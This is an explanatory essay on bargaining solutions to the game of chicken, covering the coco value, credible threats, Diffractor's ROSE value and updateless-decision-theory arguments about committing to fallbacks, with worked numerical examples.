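A shorter paper, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), lists five axioms that together leave the coco value as the only possible solution:

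- **Pareto optimality:** the two players' values add up to the largest total they could achieve together.
- **Payoff dominance:** a player who gets more than the other in every cell must also get more from the bargain.
- **Shift invariance:** if a player receives a fixed bonus in every cell, that player's value rises by exactly the bonus.
- **Redundant strategies:** adding a strategy that only reproduces a mixture of existing ones changes nothing.
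- **Monotonicity in strategies:** an extra strategy never lowers the value of the player who receives it.

Chicken shows how the axioms lead to a single answer. Suppose an arbitrator uses a rule that satisfies all five, and Ben gains a new option that pays both drivers 0 whatever Ana does. By monotonicity, this option cannot lower Ben's value. The largest possible total is still 0, so the option cannot raise Ana's value. Then removing Ana's option to swerve cannot raise her value either.

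Ana must now go straight, so the possible payoffs are (+1, −1), (−10, −10) and (0, 0), depending on what Ben does. She never gets less than he does. If she received a tiny bonus in every cell, she would always get more, and payoff dominance would give her the larger value. Shift invariance lets us subtract the bonus, and since it can be arbitrarily small, her value without it is at least as large as Ben's. The two values add up to 0, so hers is at least 0. Neither change to the game could have raised her value, so it was at least 0 in the original game too. The same argument shows that Ben's value is at least 0, so both are exactly 0.

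This argument relies heavily on monotonicity. Critics reject monotonicity because it can reward a player for having an option that nobody would sensibly use.

### What the view assumes

Nash's theory needs someone to enforce threats as well as agreements. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, quotes Nash's admission that it requires "a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments". In Chicken, this umpire would have to stop Ana from swerving if the talks failed, even though she would then want to. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, modelled the bargaining as alternating offers with a risk of breakdown, both with and without commitment to threats. Their results matched those of the standard models only when they added assumptions, which they take to be hidden in the usual analysis.

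The coco value also requires that the players can make side payments and that their payoffs are linear in money, meaning an extra dollar is always worth the same to a player. Requiring side payments is a small restriction in chicken, because a weighted coin toss can produce any split of the payoffs between one driver's best outcome and the other's. Nash's product rule, which doesn't need money, gives the same payoffs of −0.25 and +0.25 when the crash payoffs are −10 and −9.5.

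Measuring payoffs in money matters more. Suppose Ana is richer than Ben and would pay twice as much as he would for every improvement, so that her payoffs are +2, 0, −2 and −20 while his stay the same. If they cannot pay each other, Nash's theory still gives a fair coin toss, because doubling all of one player's payoffs doesn't change what she prefers. If they can, her fallback is to swerve, since she would lose 10 more than he would in a crash. The largest total comes from letting her go straight, which is worth 2 to her and −1 to Ben. The coco value is (−1, +2), so she goes straight and pays him 3. The player with more money at stake has more to lose if bargaining breaks down, and the other player can charge for that.

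### The case for the view

Supporters of this view start by noting that ordinary game theory gives too many answers. Chicken has three equilibria, and the Kalais point out that games with contracts and voluntary commitments have large sets of them. They argue that game theory should recommend a single answer. The coco value is unique, and a computer can find it efficiently because the team part and the competitive part are both easy to solve.

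Several theorists also reached the same answer separately. The Kalais show that Nash's solution agrees with those of Howard Raiffa, Reinhard Selten, and Ehud Kalai and Robert Rosenthal whenever two players know all the payoffs and can pay each other. These theorists divide the gains from an agreement in different ways when the players can't make payments, but when they can, all the rules give both players the same increase over the disagreement point. Kohlberg and Neyman start from a different set of axioms, designed for any number of players, and get the coco value when there are two. The agreement is weaker evidence that threats should count, because all these solutions assume that the players can use them.

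The Kalais address much of their argument to an arbitrator who wants an efficient and fair result. They show that two self-interested players could choose the coco value voluntarily, though they do not offer it as a description of how people actually bargain. In one of their procedures, each player says yes or no to arbitration and also commits to a fallback. If either says no, both must play their fallbacks. If both say yes, they choose how to play the game, and the arbitrator then arranges a payment between them. Each player ends up with half of the players' combined earnings, plus or minus half the difference between what the two would have earned from their fallbacks.

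In chicken, both drivers can accept arbitration, name going straight as their fallback, and then swerve. Each gets 0. If Ana refuses, Ben will go straight and the best she can get is −1, so she has no reason to refuse. However, the Kalais also prove that every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium in which both players refuse arbitration. If Ana expects Ben to refuse and swerve, she can refuse too, go straight and get +1.

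Abreu and Pearce give a different reason to expect Nash's terms, one that doesn't require an umpire to enforce the threats. In their 2007 model, two equally patient players repeatedly play the same game while they bargain, and they can sign an enforceable contract at any time. If both are known to be rational, almost any efficient division can be an equilibrium. Abreu and Pearce then add a small chance that each player mechanically follows a fixed plan. A rational player can gain by imitating such a player, and each side waits for the other to give in.

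As the chance of meeting a real type of this kind shrinks towards zero, each player can secure almost exactly the payoff in Nash's theory by demanding it, accepting nothing less, and carrying out the threat that Nash recommends until the other side concedes. A later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015), reaches Nash's terms in repeated games by another route, and finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in a game played once. The argument fits a trade dispute, in which each side can do a little damage at a time and still settle later. It fits two drivers on a narrow road less well, because once they have carried out their threats there is nothing left to bargain over.

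## The view that only a best response counts as a fallback

Nash's theory needs an umpire because the drivers would not choose to carry out their fallbacks. On a rival view, this is a reason to disregard their threats, since a fallback counts only if it would be the player's best response when the time came to use it.

### Credible threats

The idea goes back to the economist Reinhard Selten, who introduced subgame perfection in 1965 and shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with Nash and John Harsanyi. In the *Award ceremony speech*, Mäler explained that subgame perfection excludes threats that are empty because the player has no interest in carrying them out.

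Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, gives a standard example. A firm earns 300 while it has a market to itself, and a newcomer can enter at a cost of 10. If the firm then shares the market, it earns 50 and the newcomer makes 40. If it starts a price war, it earns nothing and the newcomer loses 10. The newcomer would stay out if it believed the firm would start a price war. But once the newcomer has entered, a price war would cost the firm the 50 it could earn by sharing, so the newcomer ignores the threat and enters. Even a small chance that the newcomer will enter by mistake makes sharing the better plan for the firm.

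Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, noted that one cannot tell from a payoff table whether an equilibrium is subgame perfect, since the table leaves out the order of moves. The coco value depends only on such a table, so it gives empty threats the same weight as credible ones.

In chicken, the credibility test rules out the crash as a disagreement point, but not every threat to go straight. Suppose the drivers move at the same time after the talks fail. Going straight is a credible fallback for Ana if both drivers expect Ben to swerve. It isn't credible if Ben's fallback is also to go straight, since each driver would then do better by swerving.

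Selten himself found a case where the test gives an implausible answer. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) describes a chain with branches in 20 towns that faces one potential competitor in each town in turn. The chain earns 5 in a town if the competitor stays out, 2 if it shares the market and 0 if it fights. In the last town it has nobody left to deter, so it will share. Fighting in the 19th town therefore deters nobody, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Every competitor enters, and the chain earns 40 in all. But Trockel (1986) calculates in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* that a chain that fought the first seven entrants and deterred the next nine would already have 45.

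Later models restored deterrence by assuming that the competitors see a small chance that the chain prefers to fight. Trockel restored it without that assumption, by having the chain choose its response in each town before it learns whether the competitor has entered. The paradox matters less for two drivers who meet once, because they have no later opponents to deter.

### A reward for inventing harms

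The pseudonymous writer Diffractor criticises the coco value on similar grounds in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, because it gives everyone a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting other people. Suppose Ana acquires a weapon that costs her nothing to use and that Ben would pay $1,000 to avoid. Her threat moves the difference between their fallback payoffs by $1,000 in her favour. The coco value gives her half of this, so Ben pays her $500 and she never uses the weapon.

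The same thing can happen in chicken. Suppose Ana has a device that can take 4 from Ben whatever he does, at almost no cost to her. The coco value changes from (0, 0) to almost (+2, −2). She goes straight, and he swerves and pays her about 1, so she gets nearly twice what she would get from winning alone. If Ben builds the same device, the value returns to (0, 0). Suppose each device costs 0.5 to build. Building one raises its owner's share by about 2 whether or not the other driver builds one, so both build one, and each ends up 0.5 worse off than if neither had.

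Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, analysed an arms race of this kind. In their model, two sides claim the same land, and each divides its labour between making guns and producing goods. More guns give a side a better chance of winning a war but leave it with less to consume. The two sides then divide the land peacefully by a rule that they both know in advance:

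- **Split the surplus:** both sides gain the same amount compared with going to war.
- **Kalai–Smorodinsky:** both sides get the same fraction of the most they could gain.
- **Equal sacrifice:** both sides give up the same amount compared with the best deal the other would accept.

If the two sides start out equal, each gets half the land under every rule, so their guns gain them nothing. They still build the most guns when they split the surplus and the fewest under equal sacrifice, which leaves them best off. When they split the surplus, a side keeps the whole benefit of its own guns, but both sides bear the loss because guns shrink the total left to divide. Under equal sacrifice, a side's guns directly reduce the best result it could hope for and help it only indirectly, by reducing the other side's best result. This ranking of the rules may not hold if the two sides are very unequal.

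Anbarci and colleagues conclude that norms against threats can save resources even where everybody arms. Their result supports Diffractor's worry, since the coco value also splits the surplus equally. It gives less support to the credibility test. The guns in the model would change what happened in a war, so a rule that ignored only empty threats would still reward a side for building guns.

### A car built without a steering wheel

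Anyone who rejects the coco value must also reject at least one of its five axioms. Diffractor rejects monotonicity in strategies, the axiom that an extra option never lowers a player's value, and uses chicken to show why. Suppose Ana's car came from the factory without a steering wheel. She can only go straight, through no fault of her own, so any sensible opponent swerves and she gets +1. If someone then fits a steering wheel, Ben can demand that she swerve some of the time, so the extra option lowers her payoff.

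This is a fair description of ordinary play, but the coco value gives a different result. Without a steering wheel, Ana can only reach (+1, −1) if Ben swerves or (−10, −10) if he goes straight. These outcomes are worth +1 and 0 to her in the competitive part of the game. Ben's better fallback is therefore to go straight, which makes the minmax value 0. The best total is also 0, so the coco value is (0, 0), the same as when she could steer. To reach it, Ben would have to swerve and Ana would have to pay him 1 for not crashing into her.

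The disagreement is about whether Ben would carry out his threat to go straight. Doing so would lower his payoff from −1 to −10, so Ana has no reason to pay him unless an umpire would force him to do it. With such an umpire, the payment is sensible and the coco value is right. The example therefore counts against the axiom only when there is no such umpire, as is usual in real driving.

Diffractor traces the mistake to the proof that the coco value is unique, at the step that relies on this axiom. Diffractor objects that people might well pay off someone who cannot help harming them, yet refuse to pay someone who could choose to do something else.

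### Equilibria as fallbacks

Diffractor's proposed repair keeps the equal split of the surplus but requires the two fallbacks to form a Nash equilibrium. The reasoning is that talks sometimes fail, and when they do, a player will regret a fallback chosen only to frighten the other side but not one that was a best response.

The repair leaves some bargains unchanged. The Kalais' hot-dog sellers still get $95 and $145, because their fallbacks already form an equilibrium. Other bargains change a lot. In Kohlberg and Neyman's game, the bargain moves from (3, 3) to the only equilibrium, (1, 5), so a player no longer gains from being able to spoil the result for both.

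Diffractor would also allow correlated equilibria, since players who can carry out a joint agreement could presumably use a shared coin if the talks failed. Correlated equilibria are also much easier to compute than Nash equilibria. But chicken has many of them, and they lead to very different bargains:

| Fallbacks | Disagreement point | Surplus to share | Final payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana goes straight, Ben swerves | +1, −1 | 0 | +1, −1 |
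| Ben goes straight, Ana swerves | −1, +1 | 0 | −1, +1 |
| Each goes straight one time in ten | −0.1, −0.1 | 0.2 | 0, 0 |
| Fair coin toss | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |

If one driver's fallback is to go straight and the other's is to swerve, there is no surplus to divide, so the choice of fallbacks determines the whole outcome of the bargain. Each driver wants the equilibrium in which the other swerves, so they are back to their original conflict. Tossing a weighted coin to choose between the two equilibria can produce any division in between. Diffractor offers no principled way to choose among these fallbacks and lists this as one of the proposal's two big problems, along with how to extend the rule to more than two players.

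With the standard payoffs, the drivers could appeal to symmetry and settle on (0, 0). They can't appeal to symmetry if a crash would give Ana −100 and Ben only −2. The mixed equilibrium favours the driver who would lose more in a crash, as it did without bargaining. It gives Ana −0.01 and Ben −0.5, and splitting the surplus equally leaves her with about +0.25 and him with about −0.25. A fair coin would give them 0 each, and the coco value would give Ana −1.

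### The ROSE value

In September 2022, Diffractor proposed a different rule, the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, which gives a single answer when the players can pay each other. In the thought experiment behind it, a coin flip decides which player has the initiative. That player commits to a move, and the other can respond only with whatever is best for itself. The player with the initiative then offers the other just enough money to choose whatever gives the two of them the largest total.

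Let *S* be the most that a player can extract in this way. For Ana, it is the largest value, over all her possible moves, of

(largest total payoff given her move) − (most that Ben could get given her move).

The ROSE values are then:

- Ana's value = ½ × (largest total in the game) + ½(*S* for Ana − *S* for Ben)
- Ben's value = ½ × (largest total in the game) − ½(*S* for Ana − *S* for Ben)

This is the coco formula with one change. The coco value compares how far each player can get ahead of the other, while the ROSE value compares how much each can get when the opponent always chooses its own best response.

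If Ana commits to going straight in chicken, the largest possible total payoff is 0, when Ben swerves, and the most Ben can get is −1. She can therefore extract 0 − (−1) = 1, and no other move gives her more. Ben can also extract 1, so the ROSE value is (0, 0), the same as a fair coin toss.

The size of the crash doesn't matter as long as each driver would rather swerve than crash. Ana's harmful device doesn't help her either, because using it lowers both the total and Ben's best payoff by 4. Diffractor proved that harm of this kind, which doesn't lower the payoff of the player who inflicts it, never changes the ROSE value, however large the harm is.

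If Ana has no steering wheel, she can still extract 1. Ben's best commitment is to swerve, which leaves a total of 0 and gives Ana +1, so the amount he can extract is −1. The ROSE value is (+1, −1), in line with ordinary play. The table shows Ana's share under each rule:

| Game | Coco value | Equilibrium fallbacks | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard payoffs | 0 | Anything from −1 to +1 | 0 |
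| A crash costs Ana 10 and Ben 9.5 | −0.25 | Anything from −1 to +1 | 0 |
| Ana can take 4 from Ben at almost no cost | Almost +2 | Anything from −1 to +1 | 0 |
| Ana's car has no steering wheel | 0 | +1 | +1 |

Diffractor admits that the protection works only against harms that a player can inflict whatever the other does, and not against conditional threats, which make some of the other player's moves worse than others. Going straight is a conditional threat, because it does Ben far more damage if he goes straight too. Under this rule, such threats still benefit the player who can make them, but making them more destructive doesn't increase the benefit. A driver who could only swerve would have a ROSE value of −1, and gaining the ability to go straight raises it to 0, whether the other driver would lose 2 or 2,000 in a crash.

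In later comments, Diffractor described a new candidate that seemed to solve the problem, but then found that it did not. Diffractor later reported another that provably does, though much work remained. A game may also have several ROSE solutions if the players cannot pay each other. Diffractor suggests that the players bargain again over which one to choose, and expects each round to leave less in dispute, but has not proved this.

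One reader raised a more practical objection. Suppose Ben has baked a loaf that he can only sell to Ana or throw away. She values it at $5, but under the ROSE value she pays him next to nothing because he has no better option. Under the coco value she would pay $2.50. The ROSE value treats refusing to sell like a threat to do harm, so an honest baker could not recover the cost of the flour. The reader noted that Ben could avoid this by agreeing on a price before he bakes.

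### Giving up options on purpose

Diffractor's example concerns a car that never had a steering wheel, but the payoff table is the same if Ana throws hers away. If she does this before the talks and Ben sees it, her ROSE value rises from 0 to +1 and the equilibrium rule also guarantees her +1, but her coco value stays at 0. The axiom that Diffractor gives up was therefore useful, because it prevented players from improving their bargain by destroying their own options. Players have an incentive to invent harms under the coco value and to make themselves unable to back down under the two alternatives.

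Rasmusen's analysis of nuisance suits shows how this can work outside chicken. A plaintiff with little chance of winning sues in the hope of a settlement. Suppose his expected award at trial is 10, and the trial would cost him 20 and the defendant 60. Going to trial would leave him 10 worse off, so the defendant knows that he will drop the case and offers him nothing. The defendant's larger costs make no difference to this outcome, but under the coco value they would lead the defendant to pay the plaintiff 30.

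Now suppose the plaintiff pays his lawyer the 20 in advance and cannot get it back. A trial would then bring him 10 at no further cost, so his threat is credible. The defendant would lose 70 at trial and will pay up to that amount to settle. If the plaintiff can make a final offer, he collects 70, which leaves him with 50 after the lawyer's fee, minus the cost of filing the suit.

The defendant could respond by paying for lawyers in advance too. Rasmusen suggests this may be one reason large companies keep lawyers on salary. But the plaintiff decides whether and when to sue, so he can usually commit first, and the defendant's spending is wasted if nobody sues.

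The plaintiff needs the prepaid fee, and Ana needs to lose her steering wheel, because each would otherwise back down when the time came. A commenter on Diffractor's post replied that an updateless agent could keep the wheel and adopt the policy of going straight if bargaining breaks down.

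## The view that a policy chosen in advance should go straight if bargaining fails

The comment objected to Diffractor's argument that a fallback of going straight shouldn't count if Ben wouldn't want to use it. The commenter called this very updateful reasoning, because Diffractor judges the fallback from the position of a driver who already knows the talks have failed. An agent that follows FDT, or its close relative updateless decision theory (UDT), judges the whole policy from before the talks began. If a fallback of going straight will make Ana give in, Ben has a good reason to adopt it.

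### The argument and its hidden premise

The comment gives the argument in a few sentences. Filled out and applied to Ana, it runs as follows:

1. Before the talks, Ana can choose any policy, including one of going straight if they fail.
2. She should choose the policy that brings her the highest payoff in what actually happens. A crash that her policy prevents doesn't count against it.
3. *(Unstated)* Ben's bargaining depends on Ana's fallback. He knows it or can predict it, and he accepts terms that are better for her if it is to go straight.
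4. With that fallback, she therefore gets a better deal, and the crash never happens.
5. So she should choose going straight as her fallback, and Ben should do the same for the same reason.
6. The coco value takes a crash as the disagreement point. Since these two drivers really would crash after a breakdown, that assumption isn't absurd.

The comment's argument depends on what Ben knows about Ana's fallback, which the comment doesn't mention. Suppose Ben would agree to a fair coin toss whatever her fallback was, and would go straight if the talks failed. Her fallback would then matter only if the talks failed, when going straight would bring her −10 and swerving −1, so even an updateless agent would choose to swerve.

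In Nash's theory, an umpire enforces both players' fallbacks. Without an umpire, Ben has to predict what Ana will do, which is easiest if both are computer programs that can inspect each other. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes a simple program of this kind. The program demands everything if it can prove the other program would eventually accept. Otherwise it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree.

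In chicken, demanding everything means insisting on +1, and accepting half means letting a fair coin decide who goes straight. This program gets +1 against a program that always gives in eventually. Two copies of it settle on the coin toss, because neither ever accepts less than half and so neither can prove that the other would. It crashes against a program that insists on going straight six times in ten, because agreeing to that would mean accepting less than half.

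The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that this kind of transparency might make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive, but might also let agents verify each other's commitments to cooperate. Two human drivers can see much less of each other's reasoning, so the unstated premise holds less well for them.

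### Three policies compared

Ana could follow one of three policies:

- **Always go straight:** she refuses every deal.
- **Go straight only after a breakdown:** she offers the fair coin toss, obeys the coin if Ben agrees, and goes straight if he doesn't.
- **Swerve after a breakdown:** she offers the same coin toss but swerves if he refuses it.

Her payoff depends on who the other driver is:

| Ana's policy | Predictor | Stubborn opponent | Driver with the same policy |
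|---|---|---|---|
| Always go straight | +1 | −10 | −10 |
| Go straight only after a breakdown | 0 | −10 | 0 with a deal, −10 without |
| Swerve after a breakdown | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The predictor swerves if he foresees that Ana will always go straight. If he foresees that she will go straight only if bargaining fails, he can get 0 by accepting the coin toss or at best −1 by refusing it, so he accepts. If he foresees that she will swerve when bargaining fails, he refuses the coin toss and goes straight. A stubborn opponent makes no deals and always goes straight, so Ana avoids a crash with him only if her policy is to swerve when bargaining fails.

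Against the predictor, always going straight does better than offering the coin toss. Ana could also keep the fallback of going straight and ask for more than an even chance. The predictor would accept a weighted coin that let her go straight 95 times in 100, because he would get −0.9 by accepting and −1 by refusing. So the commenter's argument supports a harsh fallback but gives her no reason to offer fair terms. That reason comes from the last column of the table, because two drivers who both insist on going straight 95 times in 100 can't agree and they crash.

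The best policy therefore depends on whom Ana expects to meet. Suppose half of the other drivers are predictors, 2% are stubborn, and the remaining 48% are copies of her who share whatever policy she chooses. Suppose also that talks between copies fail with probability *f*, for instance because a message gets lost. Her average payoffs are:

- always going straight: 0.5 − 0.2 − 4.8 = −4.5
- going straight only after a breakdown: −0.2 − 4.8*f*
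- swerving after a breakdown: −0.5 − 0.02 = −0.52

Going straight only after a breakdown is the best policy if *f*, the rate at which talks between copies fail, is below 1/15, or about 7%. If talks fail more often, she should swerve after a breakdown.

### How often the talks can fail

The argument depends on Ben giving way, so that the crash never happens. But talks can fail for reasons unrelated to Ana's fallback. Let *e* be the probability that they do. If both drivers' fallback is to go straight, they agree on the coin toss with probability 1 − *e* and crash with probability *e*, so each gets −10*e* on average. If Ana's fallback is to swerve and Ben's is to go straight, she gets −1 with or without a deal, because any deal will reflect that she would otherwise swerve. Going straight is therefore the better fallback for her only if *e* is below 1/10.

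The table of fallbacks from Nash's theory needs only one change to allow for this:

| | Ben's fallback is to swerve | Ben's fallback is to go straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's fallback is to swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Ana's fallback is to go straight** | +1, −1 | −10*e*, −10*e* |

This is Nash's table if *e* is 0, and the original game of chicken if *e* is 1, because the talks then always fail. Below *e* = 1/10, going straight is the better fallback whatever the other driver chooses, as in Nash's theory. Above 1/10, the choice of fallbacks becomes a milder game of chicken. At *e* = 1/5, for example, if both drivers choose going straight, each gets −2, and either would do better by switching to swerving. Each driver then wants to be the one whose fallback is to go straight, so choosing fallbacks in advance doesn't resolve the conflict between them.

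The unstated premise also has a measurable effect on the threshold. Let *h* be the amount by which Ana's deal improves if her fallback is to go straight instead of swerving. She gains *h* when the talks succeed and loses an extra 9 when they fail and Ben goes straight. The harsher fallback therefore pays only if

(1 − *e*)*h* > 9*e*, which means *e* < *h*/(9 + *h*).

In the example above, Ben adjusts his terms fully to her fallback. Her deal improves from −1 to 0, so *h* is 1 and the threshold is 10%. If he only half believes her and improves his offer by 0.5, the threshold falls to about 5%, and if he improves it by 0.1, to about 1%. If he ignores her fallback, *h* is 0 and the policy never benefits her.

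A more destructive crash also lowers the threshold. If a crash gives each driver a payoff of −*D* instead of −10, and *h* is 1, the talks must fail less often than once in *D* attempts. When *D* is 1,000, *e* must be below 0.1%. The coco value doesn't reflect this risk. It is 0 for both drivers whether *D* is 10 or 1,000, because it is calculated as if they always reach an agreement.

Diffractor's post already contained an answer to the commenter, that players will regret such a fallback if the talks fail. If *e* is above 1/10, Ana will regret the policy itself, because she would have done better on average with a fallback of swerving. An updateless agent has to accept this criticism. If *e* is below 1/10, she will regret the policy only when the talks fail. At *e* = 1/20, she loses 0.5 on average, while she would lose 1 with a fallback of swerving. After each crash she wishes she had swerved,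 but she would choose the same policy again.

Diffractor's rule goes further than the first kind of regret justifies. It excludes going straight as a fallback even if bargaining almost never fails, because it uses the updateful standard that the commenter rejects.

### Stubborn opponents

Macé, Clifton and Kollin reach the same threshold in a different way in *Open-minded updatelessness*. In their version of chicken, the agent again faces a predictor who moves first. The predictor is usually "normal" and responds to her policy, but with probability *p* he is "crazy", which makes him a stubborn opponent.

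Their payoffs differ slightly from the standard ones. The agent still gets −10 in a crash and −1 if she swerves alone, but she gets 0 instead of +1 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves. That is still her best outcome. If her policy is to go straight regardless, she gets 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a crazy one, for an average of −10*p*. If her policy is to swerve whenever she sees him go straight, both kinds of predictor go straight and she always gets −1. So going straight is better only if *p* is below 1/10.

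This matches the earlier result because winning is worth 0 in their game, just as the coin toss is worth 0 under the standard payoffs. If winning were worth +1, an agent that always went straight would average 1 − 11*p*, and the threshold would be 2/11, or about 18%. A driver who wins outright can tolerate a higher risk of crashing than one who settles for a coin toss, although her harsher demand may also raise that risk.

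Macé and colleagues use the word "crazy" broadly. It includes predictors who go straight by mistake, or because they wrongly predicted that the agent would swerve. A "crazy" predictor can also be rational. He may have committed himself based on an idea of fairness that the agent has never considered. Or evolution may have given him a preference for crashing, and here they cite a model by Abreu and Sethi.

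A driver who throws away his steering wheel because he expects Ana to yield is not stubborn in this sense. If her policy had been to go straight, he would have foreseen it and kept the wheel. Ana can't tell him from a stubborn driver on the road, but her policy affects which kind she sees going straight. If she never swerves, drivers who predict her accurately give way, and only stubborn drivers go straight.

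This makes the policy hard to carry out. Suppose 5% of drivers are stubborn and the rest accept the coin toss. Ana reaches a deal with 19 drivers out of 20 and goes straight at the twentieth, although by then she can be sure that he won't swerve. An updateless agent accepts this because the policy lowers her average payoff by only 0.5, though whether going through with the crash is rational is a further question. DiGiovanni makes the general point in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that agents won't necessarily avoid a conflict just because it would hurt everyone involved, since under uncertainty some may find the risk worth taking in advance.

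How well the policy works also depends on how accurately Ana estimates the share of stubborn drivers. If she believes that 5% are stubborn but the true figure is 20%, she expects to lose 0.5 on average but actually loses 2, twice what she would have lost by swerving every time.

### Opponents that the agent had not thought of

Ana may have chosen her policy before it occurred to her that a driver could be stubborn. Macé and colleagues call this unawareness, which is different from thinking the possibility unlikely. In their example, the agent at first knows only about normal predictors, so she expects everyone to swerve if her policy is to go straight regardless. Then she sees a predictor going straight, and only then realises that he may be crazy.

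A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to her original policy. An open-minded agent asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the outset, had she thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. She remains updateless in that she doesn't count this predictor's going straight as evidence that he is crazy. She still goes straight if she concludes that the probability should have been 2%, but she swerves if she has no better guide than to treat the two kinds as equally likely.

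A normal predictor can exploit this open-mindedness. He foresees that if he goes straight, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so he goes straight and she gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, he would have swerved and she would have got 0. Macé and colleagues also consider a compromise, in which the agent reconsiders her policy unless doing so would let someone exploit her. Under this compromise, she keeps going straight in chicken, as a closed-minded agent would.

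Macé and colleagues prefer the open-minded agent even though others can sometimes exploit her. In their example, if half of all predictors are crazy, an agent who never swerves averages −5, while the open-minded agent gets −1, so she does much better despite being exploited. But the probability of one half is arbitrary. They leave open how an agent should set these probabilities, and say it is unrealistic here to treat all possibilities as equally likely. The commenter's argument also depends on such a probability, since without one Ana can't tell whether *e* is below 1/10.

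### Changing one's preferences before bargaining

The commenter gave a second argument for letting the crash count as the disagreement point. If the fallbacks have to form a Nash equilibrium, as Diffractor proposed, the players have an extra incentive to change their own preferences before they bargain. Doing so can move the equilibrium towards the disagreement point they would have chosen under the coco value.

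Suppose Ana can change her preferences so that a crash is worth −0.5 to her instead of −10. She now prefers a crash to swerving alone, which is worth −1, so going straight is her best move whatever Ben does. He still wants to avoid a crash, so he swerves. The game now has only one equilibrium, worth +1 to Ana and −1 to Ben, and Diffractor's rule gives her the whole +1. She never crashes, so the change does her no harm even by her old preferences.

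If Ben makes the same change, going straight is his best move too, and the only equilibrium is a crash. The drivers then share the surplus equally and get 0 each. So if both players can change what they want, requiring fallbacks to form an equilibrium brings back the disagreement point that Diffractor wanted to exclude. And if the talks fail, two drivers who no longer mind a crash will actually crash, causing all the damage they would have given something up to avoid before they changed.

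This resembles the arms race that Anbarci and colleagues studied, except that changing preferences might be free, so expense would not limit the race as it does with arms.

The commenter thought this argument wasn't very strong because, as far as they knew, the coco value doesn't give players a reason to report their preferences honestly either. The standard payoffs support this doubt. If only Ana changes her preferences, or convinces Ben that she has, her coco value also rises from 0 to +1. Even if she only appears to lose 9 in a crash instead of 10, she gets +0.5. That smaller change would not affect Diffractor's rule if the fallback was for one driver to go straight and the other to swerve, because both of those equilibria would remain. Under the ROSE value, the change to −0.5 would raise her share only from 0 to +0.25.

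So in chicken this argument gives little reason to prefer the coco value. It does show that choosing a policy is only one way to make a threat credible. An agent who changes what she wants no longer has to act against her own preferences when the talks fail, but like an agent who adopts the policy of going straight, she will crash if she meets a stubborn opponent.

### Using the results of real breakdowns

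The commenter proposed that the disagreement point should reflect what really happens when bargaining breaks down, partly for a practical reason. Players will willingly accept a bargain if it leaves them at least as well off as walking away, but a disagreement point that nobody believes in can't ensure this. The coco value gives each driver 0, but if Ana is confident that Ben would swerve after a breakdown, she can get +1 by ending the talks.

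Esteban, in *A Theory of Agreements in the Shadow of Conflict*, starts from a similar idea, that the agreement depends on how the parties would resolve the open conflict that follows if they disagree. The theory adds to the usual description of a bargaining problem a function that assigns a disagreement point to every set of possible outcomes. With one further axiom, based on the idea that nobody should do worse than they would without an agreement, the theory gives a single solution for any number of players.

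The commenter saw that if the players reach an agreement, nobody finds out what the conflict would have been like. To get around this, the commenter suggested assuming that some talks will fail and basing the disagreement point on the observed results of those failures.

Suppose Ana and Ben have a record of 100 earlier breakdowns. Ana went straight and won in 60 of them, Ben did so in 30, and they crashed in 10. Her average payoff was 0.6 − 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, and his was −0.6 + 0.3 − 1 = −1.3. Their payoffs total −2 in a breakdown and 0 in an agreement, so an agreement gives them a surplus of 2 to share. If they divide it equally, Ana gets +0.3 and Ben gets −0.3. They could do this with a weighted coin that lets Ana go straight 65 times in 100.

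Few pairs of negotiators have such a long record, so most would have to rely on what happened to other people. That evidence could mislead them, because stubborn drivers are more likely than others to end up in a breakdown and so will be overrepresented in it. If their talks failed, two drivers who usually reach agreements might crash much less often than the record suggests.

The proposal also gives the players a reason to influence the record. Suppose Ben always goes straight when bargaining fails. If Ana swerves each time, the recorded payoffs are −1 for her and +1 for him, and she gets −1 from each later bargain. If she goes straight each time, the recorded payoffs are −10 for both, and she gets 0 from each later bargain. Going straight therefore gets her 1 more than swerving in every negotiation that succeeds and 9 less in every one that fails, so she does better by going straight if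 fewer than one negotiation in ten fails.

The threshold is the same as before, but the threat has a different basis. Under Nash's theory, Ana can benefit from a threat she never has to carry out. If the disagreement point comes from real breakdowns, she can benefit from the threat only by going straight when the talks fail, and they crash whenever Ben does the same.

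## The view that threats should be resisted just enough to make them unprofitable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed resisting an unfair demand only some of the time, but often enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. This is a middle course between going straight after every breakdown, which means crashing into every stubborn opponent, and always swerving, which lets opponents exploit the agent.

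### The ultimatum rule

Yudkowsky's example is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a split of $10, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, but the proposer demands $6 and offers her $4.

The article *Ultimatum Game* describes a flaw in each of the two simplest policies. If the responder accepts every offer, a proposer who can predict this will offer her less than $5. If she refuses every offer below what she thinks is fair, they will both get nothing when the proposer's idea of a fair offer is even one cent lower than hers.

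Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts the $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6. At 83%, the proposer expects 0.83 × $6 = $4.98, just less than the $5 he would get from a fair offer. She expects 0.83 × $4 = $3.32. The more he demands, the less likely she is to accept. If he demands $9, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9, and he again expects a little less than $5.

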